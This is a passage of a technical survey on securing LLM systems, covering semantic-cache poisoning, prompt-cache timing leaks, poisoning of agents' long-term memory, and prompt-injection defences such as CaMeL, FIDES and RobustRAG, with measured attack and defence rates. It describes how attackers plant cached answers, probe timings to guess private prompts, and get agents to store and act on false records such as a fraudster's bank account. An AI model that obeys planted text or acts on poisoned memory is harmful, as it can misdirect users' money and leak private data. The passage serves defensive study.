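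Zhang and colleagues also tested a secret salt, a random string that the cache adds to every question before computing its embedding. The attacker's own copy lacks the salt, so its embeddings no longer exactly match the cache's. The best version lowered the hit rate on GPTCache by 21 percentage points, which would leave the faster attack succeeding about 62% of the time. A random number protects an ordinary hash much better. Adding the same few words to two texts probably leaves them about as similar as before, since embedding models are built to tolerate small differences in wording.

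For the same reason, writing a user's name into the question would not isolate that user's entries in a semantic cache. The system has to store each entry's owner separately and require an exact owner match as well as a similarity score above the threshold. Zhang and colleagues judge that this isolation would stop one user's planted entry from reaching another, but would also lower the hit rate and fill the cache with near-duplicates.

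They did not measure that loss, but the hit-rate formula for a fixed time limit gives a rough idea of it. Suppose 100 employees together ask the refund question ten times an hour, and answers expire after an hour. With a single shared namespace, the cache answers 91% of these questions. With a separate namespace for each of ten departments, it answers 50%, and with one for each employee, 9%.

A company could avoid part of this loss by controlling who writes to the shared namespace instead of who reads from it. Finance staff could approve a few dozen answers for everyone, while all other answers are cached only for the person who asked. An attacker could then no longer poison the shared entries by asking ordinary questions. Approved answers can still go out of date.

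### Poisoning on three public clouds

In *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues planted answers in the semantic caches of AWS, Azure and Alibaba using only an ordinary user's access. They used the default settings and filled the cache with 1,000 other questions. Between 76% and 93% of attempts succeeded, depending on the cloud and the wording of the planted question.

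Raising the similarity threshold may not help much. In their tests on GPTCache, the attack worked about equally well until the threshold passed 0.95, and a cache set that high also misses many legitimate rewordings. Wu, Ying and colleagues had seen planted answers drop off sharply above 0.75, but they used a cruder attack, so the higher figure seems safer to rely on. Genuine entries gave better protection. When the cache already held genuine questions very close to the target, it tended to return their answers instead of the planted one, much as genuine patient records displaced planted ones in the hospital experiment.

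Alibaba's default time limit is ten seconds, so an attacker would have to replant an answer up to 360 times an hour to keep it in place. That much traffic might attract attention, but the attacker can spread it over several accounts. Even an answer that appears only occasionally can reach many users.

Wu, Wang and colleagues first tested existing defences that inspect each question on its own. One of these, which Zhang and colleagues had proposed for screening new entries, uses *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. Only 22% of the questions it flagged were malicious. Classifiers trained to spot malicious prompts missed most of the planted questions unless the questions contained obvious injection phrases. The attacker's question can look normal because the harm comes from pairing its answer with someone else's question.

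After a hit, their own countermeasure therefore computes how unexpected the cached answer is as a reply to the user's actual question, and rejects the answer if the score is too high. An answer about Mount Fuji, for example, is an unlikely reply to a question about the world's highest mountain. The check caught between 81% and all of the poisoned question-answer pairs, and between 82% and 93% of its alarms were correct. A false alarm only leads to an ordinary call to the model, so an operator can set a strict limit.

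But the check measures whether an answer sounds natural, not whether it is true. Wu, Wang and colleagues give the example of recommending an obscure brand, which is a natural reply to a question about the best virtual-reality headset. The fraudster's bank account would also pass, because one account number is about as plausible as another to a language model. The outdated refund rule would pass too. A stricter check compares the cached answer with the start of a fresh one, but this requires running the full model briefly.

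### What response times reveal

A prefix cache never shows one user another user's text. But a reply starts sooner when the opening of the prompt is already cached, so a user can tell from the delay before the first word whether someone else has recently sent a prompt with the same opening. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to describe such leaks in AI services. Suppose managers at many companies use the same template to write salary letters. An outsider who shares their cache could fill in a name and an amount, send the prompt, and learn from a fast reply that the guess was right.

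Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 to see whether they shared cached prompts between users. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from another account and timed the reply. They collected 250 such timings and compared them with 250 for entirely new prompts. Random letters made accidental matches practically impossible, and the team counted a difference only if the probability of it arising by chance was less than one in 100 million.

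The audit team detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI, at least one model shared its cache among all customers. OpenAI's leak affected an embedding model, while its chat model shared entries only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. The team told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policy. OpenAI fixed the embedding model. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic also introduced separation by workspace after the audit.

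Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can learn in practice. Gu and colleagues could tell hits from misses fairly well when prompts were longer than about 1,000 tokens, but their accuracy fell towards chance as prompts got shorter. They could not reconstruct an unknown prompt token by token, partly because testing a guess also caches it, which spoils repeat measurements. They also doubt that the attack by Song and colleagues would work outside the laboratory, since it ran without network delays and used knowledge of likely prompts. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) take the threat more seriously in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, where they list attacks that recovered prompts with success rates of 89% to 99%, using roughly 110 to 310 requests per token. Both sides would probably agree that templates carry the most risk, because the attacker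 only has to guess a name or a number.

A provider could hide the timing difference by slowing every cache hit to the speed of a miss. This would still save computation, but users would lose the faster responses. Isolation instead removes the cause of the leak. vLLM shares cached prefixes among all users by default, but after a public report of the timing leak in 2025, it added an optional *cache salt*, a value sent with each request. The salt goes into the hash of the prompt's first block, which changes every later hash too, so requests with different salts share no cached blocks even if their text is identical. The operator's software should set the salt, because a user who can choose it could choose someone else's.

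The word "salt" thus covers defences that do different jobs:

| Salt | Who shares it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Random number in vLLM's or AIBrix's prefix hash | All users of the cache | Stops collisions prepared in advance |
| Secret text added to a semantic cache's questions | All users of the cache | Weakens collision attacks somewhat |
| vLLM's cache salt | Only requests to which the operator gives the same value | Separates users or customers |

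Developers who can't configure the cache can get a similar effect by putting a unique session identifier early in the prompt, as NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends. Everything after the identifier is then private to the session. If the identifier comes after the application's standard instructions, all users can still share the stored computation for those instructions.

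### Sharing only harmless prefixes

Gu and colleagues expected per-user isolation to have little effect on performance, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Chu and colleagues found that this depends on the workload. In a set of multi-turn chats, reuse within a single user's conversations was 31% and reuse between users was only 9%. In ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the figures were 7% and 25%, and in a set of tasks with common instructions they were 0% and 63%. Isolation prevents all reuse between users. On two older Llama models, it lengthened the wait for the first word by 2% to 39%, with a greater increase on the larger model.

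Selective sharing is meant to keep most of that reuse. Chu and colleagues' SafeKV system treats every new block of a prompt as private and checks it for sensitive content in the background, so users don't have to wait. Simple rules catch obvious items such as phone numbers, a small language model examines the rest, and the main model decides the cases that the small one classifies with low confidence. Blocks that pass are shared with all users. A monitor makes a block private again if the pattern of requests for it looks like probing.

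SafeKV is weakest when the small model makes a mistake with high confidence, because those cases never reach the main model. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary prompts but only about 50% accurate on longer ones where context made a detail sensitive. Pennas and colleagues give the example "I work in the only bakery in the city", which identifies a person without a name or number.

CacheSolidarity, which an earlier version of the paper called PrefixWall, tracks who reuses each block and ignores the block's meaning. It records which user created each block. When a different user reuses a block, the system flags it, and from then on only the user who created the next block can reuse the stored computation beyond that point. In the salary example, the outsider's first guess reuses the shared opening of the letter and triggers the flag. A second guess is processed no faster even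 if it is right, and using several accounts does not change this.

However, the first guess is unprotected, and so is a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. On four collections of real prompts, CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of prompts on average and the team's own version of SafeKV protected 97.0%. Pennas and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs complete protection should use full isolation.

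The two studies measured these costs and benefits:

| Test | Full isolation | Selective sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, multi-turn chat on Qwen3-235B | First word 50% slower than with full sharing | 12% slower |
| Chu and colleagues, multi-turn chat on DeepSeek-R1 | 118% slower | 34% slower |
| Chu and colleagues, tokens processed per second across workloads | Baseline | 1.36 to 2.66 times as many |
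| Pennas and colleagues, average of five workloads | Clearly below full sharing | Within 5–10% of full sharing |
| Pennas and colleagues, largest gains | Baseline | Up to 70% more reuse and 30% less delay |

SafeKV's results depend on spare hardware. When Pennas and colleagues ran SafeKV's checking model on the same graphics processor as the main model, it took memory from the cache, and some checks finished after the block being checked had left the cache. With a separate processor for the checks, SafeKV's results came close to those of CacheSolidarity, whose bookkeeping adds only 0.007 milliseconds per request. SafeKV's code was not public, so the team wrote its own version, which may differ from the original.

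A simpler arrangement may be enough for many applications. If most of the text that requests have in common is the operator's own instructions, the operator can share the stored computation for that text and isolate everything users write. In Chu and colleagues' test where all users had the same 8,192 tokens of instructions, this did slightly better than SafeKV. The operator also doesn't have to guess what is sensitive, because it knows which text is its own.

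### Harm that crosses or bypasses a namespace

Cache isolation protects users from one another only if the boundary falls between them. Azure isolates prefix caches by subscription, Amazon by account and Google by project, which separates each provider's customers. If a customer runs a chatbot for thousands of people through one account, they may all share a cache. Companies may also share a cache if a gateway sends their requests through the same account. The study *KeyPooling*, listed in the testing company Promptfoo's catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, observed cache reuse between customers in five gateway configurations that the researchers had deliberately pooled.

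An attacker who takes over an employee's account is already inside the company's namespace. They can time replies to learn about other employees' prompts, or plant answers in a company-wide semantic cache. Gu and colleagues suggest that companies set up separate organisations at the provider for groups with different access rights. For example, giving managers who handle salaries their own namespace would keep the attacker out of it unless the stolen account belonged to one of those managers.

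A shared document can put the same false record in many users' namespaces even when isolation works correctly. If the fraudster's document is in a folder that every assistant reads, each assistant can store the false bank account in its own user's namespace. The company then has to find and remove every copy.

Retrieved documents can also make a semantic cache less accurate. Some systems add them to a question before computing its embedding, so different questions with the same documents get more similar embeddings. When Wu, Ying and colleagues did this, the average similarity between questions rose from 0.77 to 0.83, and an attacker needed only 100 planted questions to achieve what had previously taken 500. Computing the embedding from the question alone would avoid this, but then the cache could miss changes in the documents.

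Isolation also doesn't protect users from entries in their own namespace. The sleeper-poisoning experiments involved such entries, because the assistant wrote the memories for the user who opened the document. In the moderation test, one person could upload both versions of the dog photo, and the system would process both under its own identity, so giving each uploader a separate namespace would make no difference.

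Users may compete for space even when their cached entries are fully isolated. According to *Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026), cached blocks share limited graphics memory, so storing new ones eventually means removing others. A user who sends many long prompts could therefore slow down another user without reading or changing any of their entries. Full isolation can make this worse, because the cache has to hold a separate copy of the same text for each user.

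Per-user namespaces reduce the number of people one planted entry can reach, but they may not prevent fraud involving the supplier's bank account. Even if the false record is only in the namespace of the employee who pays the invoices, the assistant is allowed to read it there, and the money still goes to the fraudster.

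## Limiting which memories a task may read and act on

Since the assistant has to read the memory of the employee who pays the invoices, protection against a false record there has to come from limits on what the assistant does with each record. Three permissions are involved:

- *Retrieving* a record brings it into the model's context.
- *Using it as information* means repeating it or reasoning from it as something a source said, for example that a letter gives a certain account number.
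- *Letting it authorise an action* means paying that account because the record says so.

Many memory systems grant all three at once to any record that resembles the request. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a calendar tool to show why they should be granted separately. The tool can establish that a time slot is free, but not that the user wants to book it.

### How outside text becomes a memory

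Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four routes by which an attacker's text can reach an agent's long-term memory:

- A document or web page tells the agent to remember something, and it obeys.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save whatever seems relevant, and it decides that the outside text qualifies.
- The conversation grows too long, and the summary that replaces it carries the outside text into memory.
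- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, including a step that came from the attacker.

They trace these routes to nine weaknesses. Two are in the models, which don't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source said what. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and treat all sources alike when summarising. The other five are in the surrounding software. It stores what the model writes without checking it, mixes all sources in one context, lets the length of outside text trigger a summary, and saves new procedures without inspecting them. In some agents, it also refines procedures after each run, which can entrench a planted step.

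The team's benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases. The researchers ran them on two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. They first checked whether the false record reached memory. If it did, they opened a new session with a related question and checked whether the record influenced the response.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: used once stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: used once stored |
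|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary keeps the claim | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 64.5% | 42% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58% | 62% |

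Multiplying the two rates for each attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. Since both agents ran the same model, the difference must come from their design. HERMES saves to memory more freely and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

Detectors for malicious instructions address only part of this problem. The best of four caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or repetition, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary content. For example, a supplier's letter with a false account number contains no command to detect. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks did not produce a better one. The figures may differ on other models, and the tests supplied email, Slack and web page text in a labelled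 block instead of through the agent's real tools.

### Scopes, and what each one makes the assistant forget

A scope determines which requests may retrieve a record.

| Scope | Who can retrieve the record | What the assistant forgets |
|---|---|---|
| User | One person | What it learned from colleagues |
| Project | Conversations in one project | General preferences, and work in other projects |
| Agent | One of several cooperating agents | What the other agents found out |
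| Task | One job | Lessons from earlier jobs |

ChatGPT has a setting called project-only memory, which strictly limits memory to a single project. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, conversations in the project can refer to each other, but not to the user's saved memories or to conversations elsewhere. Conversations elsewhere can't refer to them either. A project switches to this setting when its owner shares it, and it can't switch back even if every collaborator leaves. After the switch, the assistant can no longer use a member's role or preferred style unless someone adds it to the project.

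On most plans, the default setting lets conversations inside and outside a project draw on each other. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of memory, and anyone can send an email to a Gmail address.

Claude only partly isolates project memory by default, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Each project has its own memory, but Claude also uses the user's account memory in projects, and chats outside a project can refer to that project's memory. One project can't read another's memory directly, but a false record might still get from one to the other if Claude repeats it in an ordinary chat and saves it to the account memory. Turning off "Use account memory" for a project closes that route.

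When several agents share a memory, a summary also has to keep the scopes of the records it draws on. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a derived record gets the intersection of its sources' scopes, so a summary that mentions a colleague's salary and the team's holiday dates is open only to agents that may read both. TRACE, by Xiong and colleagues, uses the shared records that pass its checks to determine which of an agent's private memories the agent may retrieve, so a rejected record can't return through the private store.

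In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested a user scope on an agent that answers questions about hospital records from a memory shared by all its users, one of whom was the attacker. Giving each user a separate memory stopped every attack, but it also removed 71% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved.

Their own system kept the shared memory and checked each tool call instead, refusing any whose patient number came only from another user's records. This also stopped every attack and removed only 2% of the useful memories. The agent still wrote code for the wrong patient in 72% of the targeted questions, but none of that code ran.

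### Binding authority to origin

Scopes probably wouldn't help in the fraud example, because the fraudster's letter and the payment are likely to belong to the same project. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) limits what a retrieved record can authorise.

When the system stores a record, software outside the model logs the channel it came through and uses that to set the record's authority. Records from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, while the agent's own notes can only inform one. Outside content can't support an action, although the agent may mention it in an answer along with its source. Authority doesn't depend on a record's wording, so an outside letter written as if it came from the finance department is still outside content.

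The system then has to preserve this label as the record changes form. Louck identifies three ways in which outside content can appear to gain authority:

- *Summarising*: the agent rewrites the letter in its own words. The new note inherits the lowest authority among its sources, so it remains outside content.
- *Echoing*: a trusted tool receives the false account number and returns it. The tool's output inherits the low authority of what went into it.
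- *Repetition*: the attacker plants the same claim in several documents. Only trusted sources count as confirmation, so ten copies have no more weight than one.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) and *ClawMMU* (2026) use much the same inheritance rule. *ClawMMU* also treats the model itself as a source with the lowest authority, because injected text can influence what the model writes. Anything the model writes to memory needs the owner's approval, given directly or in advance, before it can be used to justify an action.

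Summarising does erase information about a claim's authority in practice. Zhan and colleagues presented the same claim either as the user's own statement or as coming from a source that couldn't authorise its later use. They tested seven ways of writing memories on seven models, and in 48 of the 49 combinations some claims ended up with more authority than their source had. On average, this happened to 17.8% of the unauthorised claims. The remaining combination avoided the problem only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims. In a separate test of the whole process, automatic source labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero, with almost no change in the share of legitimate tasks completed.

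An agent's own notes can mislead it even without an attacker. In an experiment in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), researchers repeatedly wrote an agent's action log back into its history. The memory writer created 171 permission records that cited only those log lines, compared with 4 in a control run. The main harm was to legitimate work, which fell by 14.3 percentage points, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

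### The check before an action

Before a payment, Louck's software reads the recipient's account number from the proposed action and checks whether any of the retrieved memories supporting it contain outside content. If none do, the payment goes ahead. If any do, it needs confirmation from at least two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier registry and the bank, or a fresh approval from the user. The approval works only once and only for that tool, account and amount, so nobody can change the account after the user agrees.

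Louck compared this design with three kinds of defence on eight models from six companies. Trust scoring allows an action if a supporting record looks harmless or several records agree. Capability control tracks untrusted data within a session but treats long-term memory as clean. Lineage tracking follows a record's links to its sources and allows the action if those links are missing.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks by summary, echo or repetition that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
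|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Capability control | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The check takes about 1.3 microseconds because it compares labels rather than calling a model. Asking a model to judge whether a memory is malicious takes about two seconds.

Louck built simplified versions of the three rival defences, so the zeros are better evidence about the principle than about any competing product. The last column also covers only actions that had two trusted confirmations. A legitimate payment without them needs the user's approval, and Louck has no data on how often real companies would have two independent sources for a routine action.

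### What the guarantee assumes

Louck checked a formal model of the design with TLC, a program that explores every state a model can reach. The model had three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it required two confirming sources. No outside record caused an action without confirmation or approval in any of the model's 3,270 reachable states. TLC also verified that no single step can break this rule, but extending the result to any number of records and sessions relies partly on a hand-written argument.

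The proof assumes that the software labels every record's origin correctly, which requires authenticated channels. It also assumes that the attacker controls neither the user's approvals nor two independent trusted sources. In a small test on three models, no attacks succeeded when one source was compromised, but 67% succeeded when two were. Requiring three sources stopped those attacks. Two services that get their data from the same supplier should count as one source, and Louck's software does this if it has data on the connection.

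A working system must also identify which memory supplied the account number. This is easy when the number appears unchanged in the payment request, but harder when the model has assembled it from several records. The guarantee covers only actions, so outside content can still bias an answer.

### Labels alone, and the cost of enforcing them

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested whether showing a model each record's label is enough to prevent wrong actions. The test used six models in a simulated office, with 150 planted items per model. With no defence, the share of planted items that went on to cause a wrong action ranged from 2% on the most resistant model to 93% on the least resistant. Visible labels reduced this to 0–1% on four models, but GPT-6.1 Terra still failed in 15% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 67%. When software enforced the labels, five models had no failures.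 Llama failed in 5% of cases, all because the simulated user approved a bad request, which it was set to do one time in ten.

Enforcement also affects genuine outside facts. When a real supplier sends a new account number, the assistant must check it with the user once, and it then counts as the user's own statement. With no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, compared with 89–100% without the defence. The 86% figure depends on how many outside facts the simulated office relied on, so it will differ in other workplaces.

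Li and colleagues found a much larger loss when they tested Louck's design on MPBench. Only 0.5% to 2.7% of attacks succeeded across four models. But when users had explicitly asked the agent to remember something, it answered correctly just 2% to 10% of the time, compared with 72% to 80% without the defence. Most of those requests reached the agent together with outside content, so the design gave the resulting memories the same low authority as that content.

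The test was stricter than Louck's design because it withheld such memories from answers as well as from actions. When Li and colleagues restricted only security-relevant values, which is closer to what Louck proposes, 39.4% of attacks succeeded, because MPBench also counts misleading answers as successful attacks.

SAFE-Mem is designed to avoid the choice by labelling each statement separately and checking the label against how the assistant would use the statement. If a web page states that a product has been approved, the assistant can use that to say what the page claims, but not to say which products the company has approved. A user's request to remember something keeps the user's authority even when a document is open at the same time. On the same four models, attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 6.2% of cases, and the agent recalled 83% to 86% of what users had asked it to remember.

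### Typed memory and controlled promotion

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, restrict what a trusted memory can contain at all. They studied agents that load memory files automatically, which lets planted text return session after session and even spread to other agents. Their design has two stores. Summaries, tool outputs and the agent's notes go into a candidate store, which never loads automatically. The software promotes a candidate to the trusted store only if it meets five conditions:

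- It fits a fixed format, or schema, such as a field for the user's preferred language.
- Its source is on the permitted list.
- Its scope is permitted.
- Its authority is no higher than a set maximum.
- Its time limit is no longer than a set maximum.

The model can propose a memory but can't promote it to trusted status. When a trusted memory loads, the model sees only the fixed fields, never the original text. The schema rejects instructions for the future, tool permissions, policies and commands, so it would reject a planted order to forward files. But a false account number would fit an account field, so the source condition would have to stop it. By contrast, Anthropic says Claude's memory never saves financial account numbers, even if the user asks.

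The schema prevents the agent from keeping free-form memories. A note that a supplier's Friday deliveries arrive late unless someone phones ahead has no obvious field. A standing instruction to ask finance before paying any new account would also be rejected, although it would protect the company. Zha and Wang accept this limitation deliberately. In their tests on one agent framework, the full set of defences blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated without disrupting ordinary work, but they published no figures on delay or on how many useful memories the schema rejects.

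### The supplier account and the refund rule

With origin-bound authority, the false supplier account stays in memory as a claim from a letter. An employee can ask about it, and the assistant can show where it came from, but the assistant can't pay the account until the registry and the bank confirm it or the employee approves the payment. The employee is probably the weak point, because someone who checks the number against the fraudster's own letter will find that it matches.

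The assistant may still retrieve, repeat and act on the old refund rule because it came from finance. Zha and Wang's schema would keep the rule out of memory because it is a policy. The rule would then belong in a sealed configuration file, where it would be just as outdated until an administrator replaced it.

Ranking records by origin can even stop the new refund rule from replacing the old one. In Motwani's enforced set-up, a value the user stated outranks any other, and SAFE-Mem keeps the record with the highest authority when two conflict. If the assistant learns of the new rule only from an email that it treats as outside content, the old rule takes precedence.

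## Processing a request afresh, without earlier context

The assistant would get the refund rule right if it ignored its memory and opened finance's current policy. A full *fresh run* also ignores cached answers and the earlier conversation, but most systems go only part of the way:

| What the system does | What it leaves out | What someone has to redo | What can still carry an old error |
|---|---|---|---|
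| Skips the cached answer | The finished answer in the semantic cache | One model call | History, memories and documents in the prompt |
| Opens a conversation without memory | Earlier messages and long-term memory | The user's explanation of the background | Instruction files and connected documents |
| Gives a subtask to a model with a clean context | Everything except the text the main agent hands over | The reading and reasoning for that subtask | The text handed over |
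| Re-reads the original source | The remembered version | Reading the source at every use | The source |

A fresh run can still use a prefix cache, since that only saves computation for text already in the prompt.

A new session can still include earlier context, because many agents load memory files automatically. According to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), user-level files usually load at every launch, and project-level files load only when the agent starts in that project's folder.

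Sub-agents start with less context. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) describes a set-up in which a specialist agent receives only the text that the coordinating agent puts in its call, not the original task, the coordinator's reasoning or other specialists' results. This keeps out errors in that material, but it also hides the purpose of the work. If a coordinator splits a harmful job into ordinary-looking steps, each specialist sees only its own step and may have no reason to refuse.

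Users can get something similar from ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats, which stay out of the chat history and don't add to memory. These are mainly privacy features, and such a chat may not be a fresh run if it reads saved memories, custom instructions or connected apps at the start. A user can check by asking for something only memory could supply, like the supplier's account number. Even a chat that reads nothing leaves the false account number in memory, so the next ordinary chat can retrieve it.

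### Confining outside text to a separate call

In a long session, an agent processes its whole history before every step, which gives planted text many chances to influence it. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AgentSys* using AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which tool results can contain an attacker's instructions. In tasks with four rounds of tool use, instructions that arrived in the first round succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 15% in the second, 6% in the third and 0% in the fourth. Persistence probably doesn't fully explain this decline, since the agent also has less time to carry out an instruction that arrives late.

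In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the *dual-model pattern*, which keeps outside text away from the model that makes decisions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how it works. A privileged model plans the task and can call tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the outside text. If an employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, the quarantined model finds the account number in the supplier's letter, and ordinary software stores it under a name such as ACCOUNT. The privileged model can pass ACCOUNT to the payment tool without seeing its contents. Because the privileged model never reads the letter, a sentence in it telling the agent to forward the company's email can't change the plan.

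The false account number still reaches the payment tool, though. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a check for this. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, it works in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and asks the quarantined model for any values the program needs from outside text.
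3. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines these records and allows or denies the call.

A policy could refuse to pay any account whose number came only from a letter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, for an example plan, that such tags keep private notes safe no matter what the quarantined model answers. The guarantee fails if an attacker can see the details of refused tool calls, because those details may depend on the notes. Showing only the refused tool's name is harmless.

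CaMeL's program has to foresee every branch of a task. FIDES, a Microsoft design described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model decide step by step. FIDES labels every value for confidentiality and trustworthiness, and hides values that are less trusted than the conversation so far. To find out whether any of three emails asks for a meeting, the planner can have a quarantined model read them and return only yes or no. That answer carries one bit of information, and a choice from eight options carries three. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it. If the planner opens hidden free text instead, the conversation becomes untrusted and the policy blocks sensitive actions such as payments.

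AgentSys, the design by Wen and colleagues, is less strict. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it needs, such as a supplier's name and account number. A short-lived worker reads the tool's output, without seeing the user's request or the conversation, and returns those fields. A separate model must approve any further tool call by the worker that could change something. The main agent accepts any result that is a readable data object, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the object's text fields can still contain an attacker's words.

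### Security gained and tasks lost

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tested a planner that writes its whole plan before any tool runs and sees only descriptions of stored results. The table shows their results on AgentDojo alongside those for the other designs:

| Design and tester | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 0, down from 152 | 50%, down from 84% |
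| CaMeL, Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0%, down from 31% | 30%, down from 64% |
| AgentSys, Wen and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.8%, down from 31% | 64%, about the same |
| SPA with label checks, Girrens and Wang | GPT-5.4 nano | 0%, down from 0.4% | 29%, down from 53% |

The FIDES completion rates are averages over four simulated workplaces. SPA's baseline is the same planner without label checks, and that planner's separation had already stopped nearly all the attacks.

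In the FIDES tests, the policy checks alone stopped every attack, even with an ordinary planner that read everything. But that planner completed only 42% of tasks, because the checks blocked most actions after it had read outside text. Hiding the text in variables raised completion to 50%, so in these tests the separate calls mainly helped the planner complete more tasks.

A better model also helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 16 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner under the same checks. But no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. About 53% of SPA's runs stopped at the label check, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to an action that required trusted data, as in paying a bill from a file.

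Researchers differ on how much usefulness CaMeL gives up. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss on AgentDojo comparatively modest, while Wen and colleagues found that CaMeL halved the number of completed tasks. This may be because GPT-4o-mini is too weak to write a whole program correctly in one attempt. However, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also found low completion, at 27.5%, on a newly generated set of attack cases. CaMeL let 2.5% of those attacks through, compared with 17.5% with no defence. PromptArmor, which filters suspicious text, let through 7.5% but completed 90% of tasks. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests only 40 cases. CaMeL would then have stopped just two more attacks than PromptArmor, while the difference in completed tasks is much too large to be chance.

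Because the same test used a recent model, no attacks succeeded on a selection of the original AgentDojo cases, even without a defence. AgentDojo's older attacks may therefore be a poor measure of how much these designs add to a current model's own resistance.

Using two models roughly doubles the number of calls, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025). At GPT-4's speed of one to two seconds per request, having the quarantined model review ten emails could take more than ten seconds. In internal tests, caching and ordinary text-parsing software cut token use and delay by up to half. These are rough figures for an old model, and the number of calls overstates the added computation if each call reads one email instead of a long history.

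### Answering from each passage separately

An assistant that searches documents usually puts all the passages it finds into one prompt, where a single planted passage can change how the model reads the rest. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduce RobustRAG, which instead has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

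For a multiple-choice question, each passage's answer counts as one vote. Suppose the system retrieves *k* passages and an attacker plants *m* of them, pushing out the *m* lowest-ranked genuine ones. If the leading answer among the remaining *k* − *m* genuine passages is ahead by more than *m* votes, the attacker can't change the result. For example, if three of ten passages are planted, seven genuine ones remain. If five of those support the answer that a refund needs approval, one supports the opposite and one gives no answer, the lead is four votes, which three planted passages can't overturn.

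Free-text answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "Everest" and "Mount Everest", can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, discards the rare ones, and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest. In the short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least min(0.2*n*, 3) answers, where *n* is the number of passages that produced an answer. A keyword must therefore appear in two answers if there are ten, but in only one if there are five or fewer, so a single planted passage can get its keyword through when most other passages contain nothing relevant.

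With RobustRAG, attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time on short-answer questions with one planted passage among ten, compared with 37% to 97% without it. On one set of news questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that 38% of the answers would stay correct whatever the planted passage contained. When five of the ten passages were planted, they could prove this for none of the answers. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary answering, well short of ten times, because each call reads only one passage.

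Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*, tested the method with five retrieved passages and up to five planted documents per question. Averaged over three sets of questions on Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Planted documents | Ordinary answering | RobustRAG | ShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 17% | 6% |
| 2 | 39% | 27% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% | 7% |
| 4 | 64% | 57% | 8% |
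| 5 | 73% | 66% | 10% |

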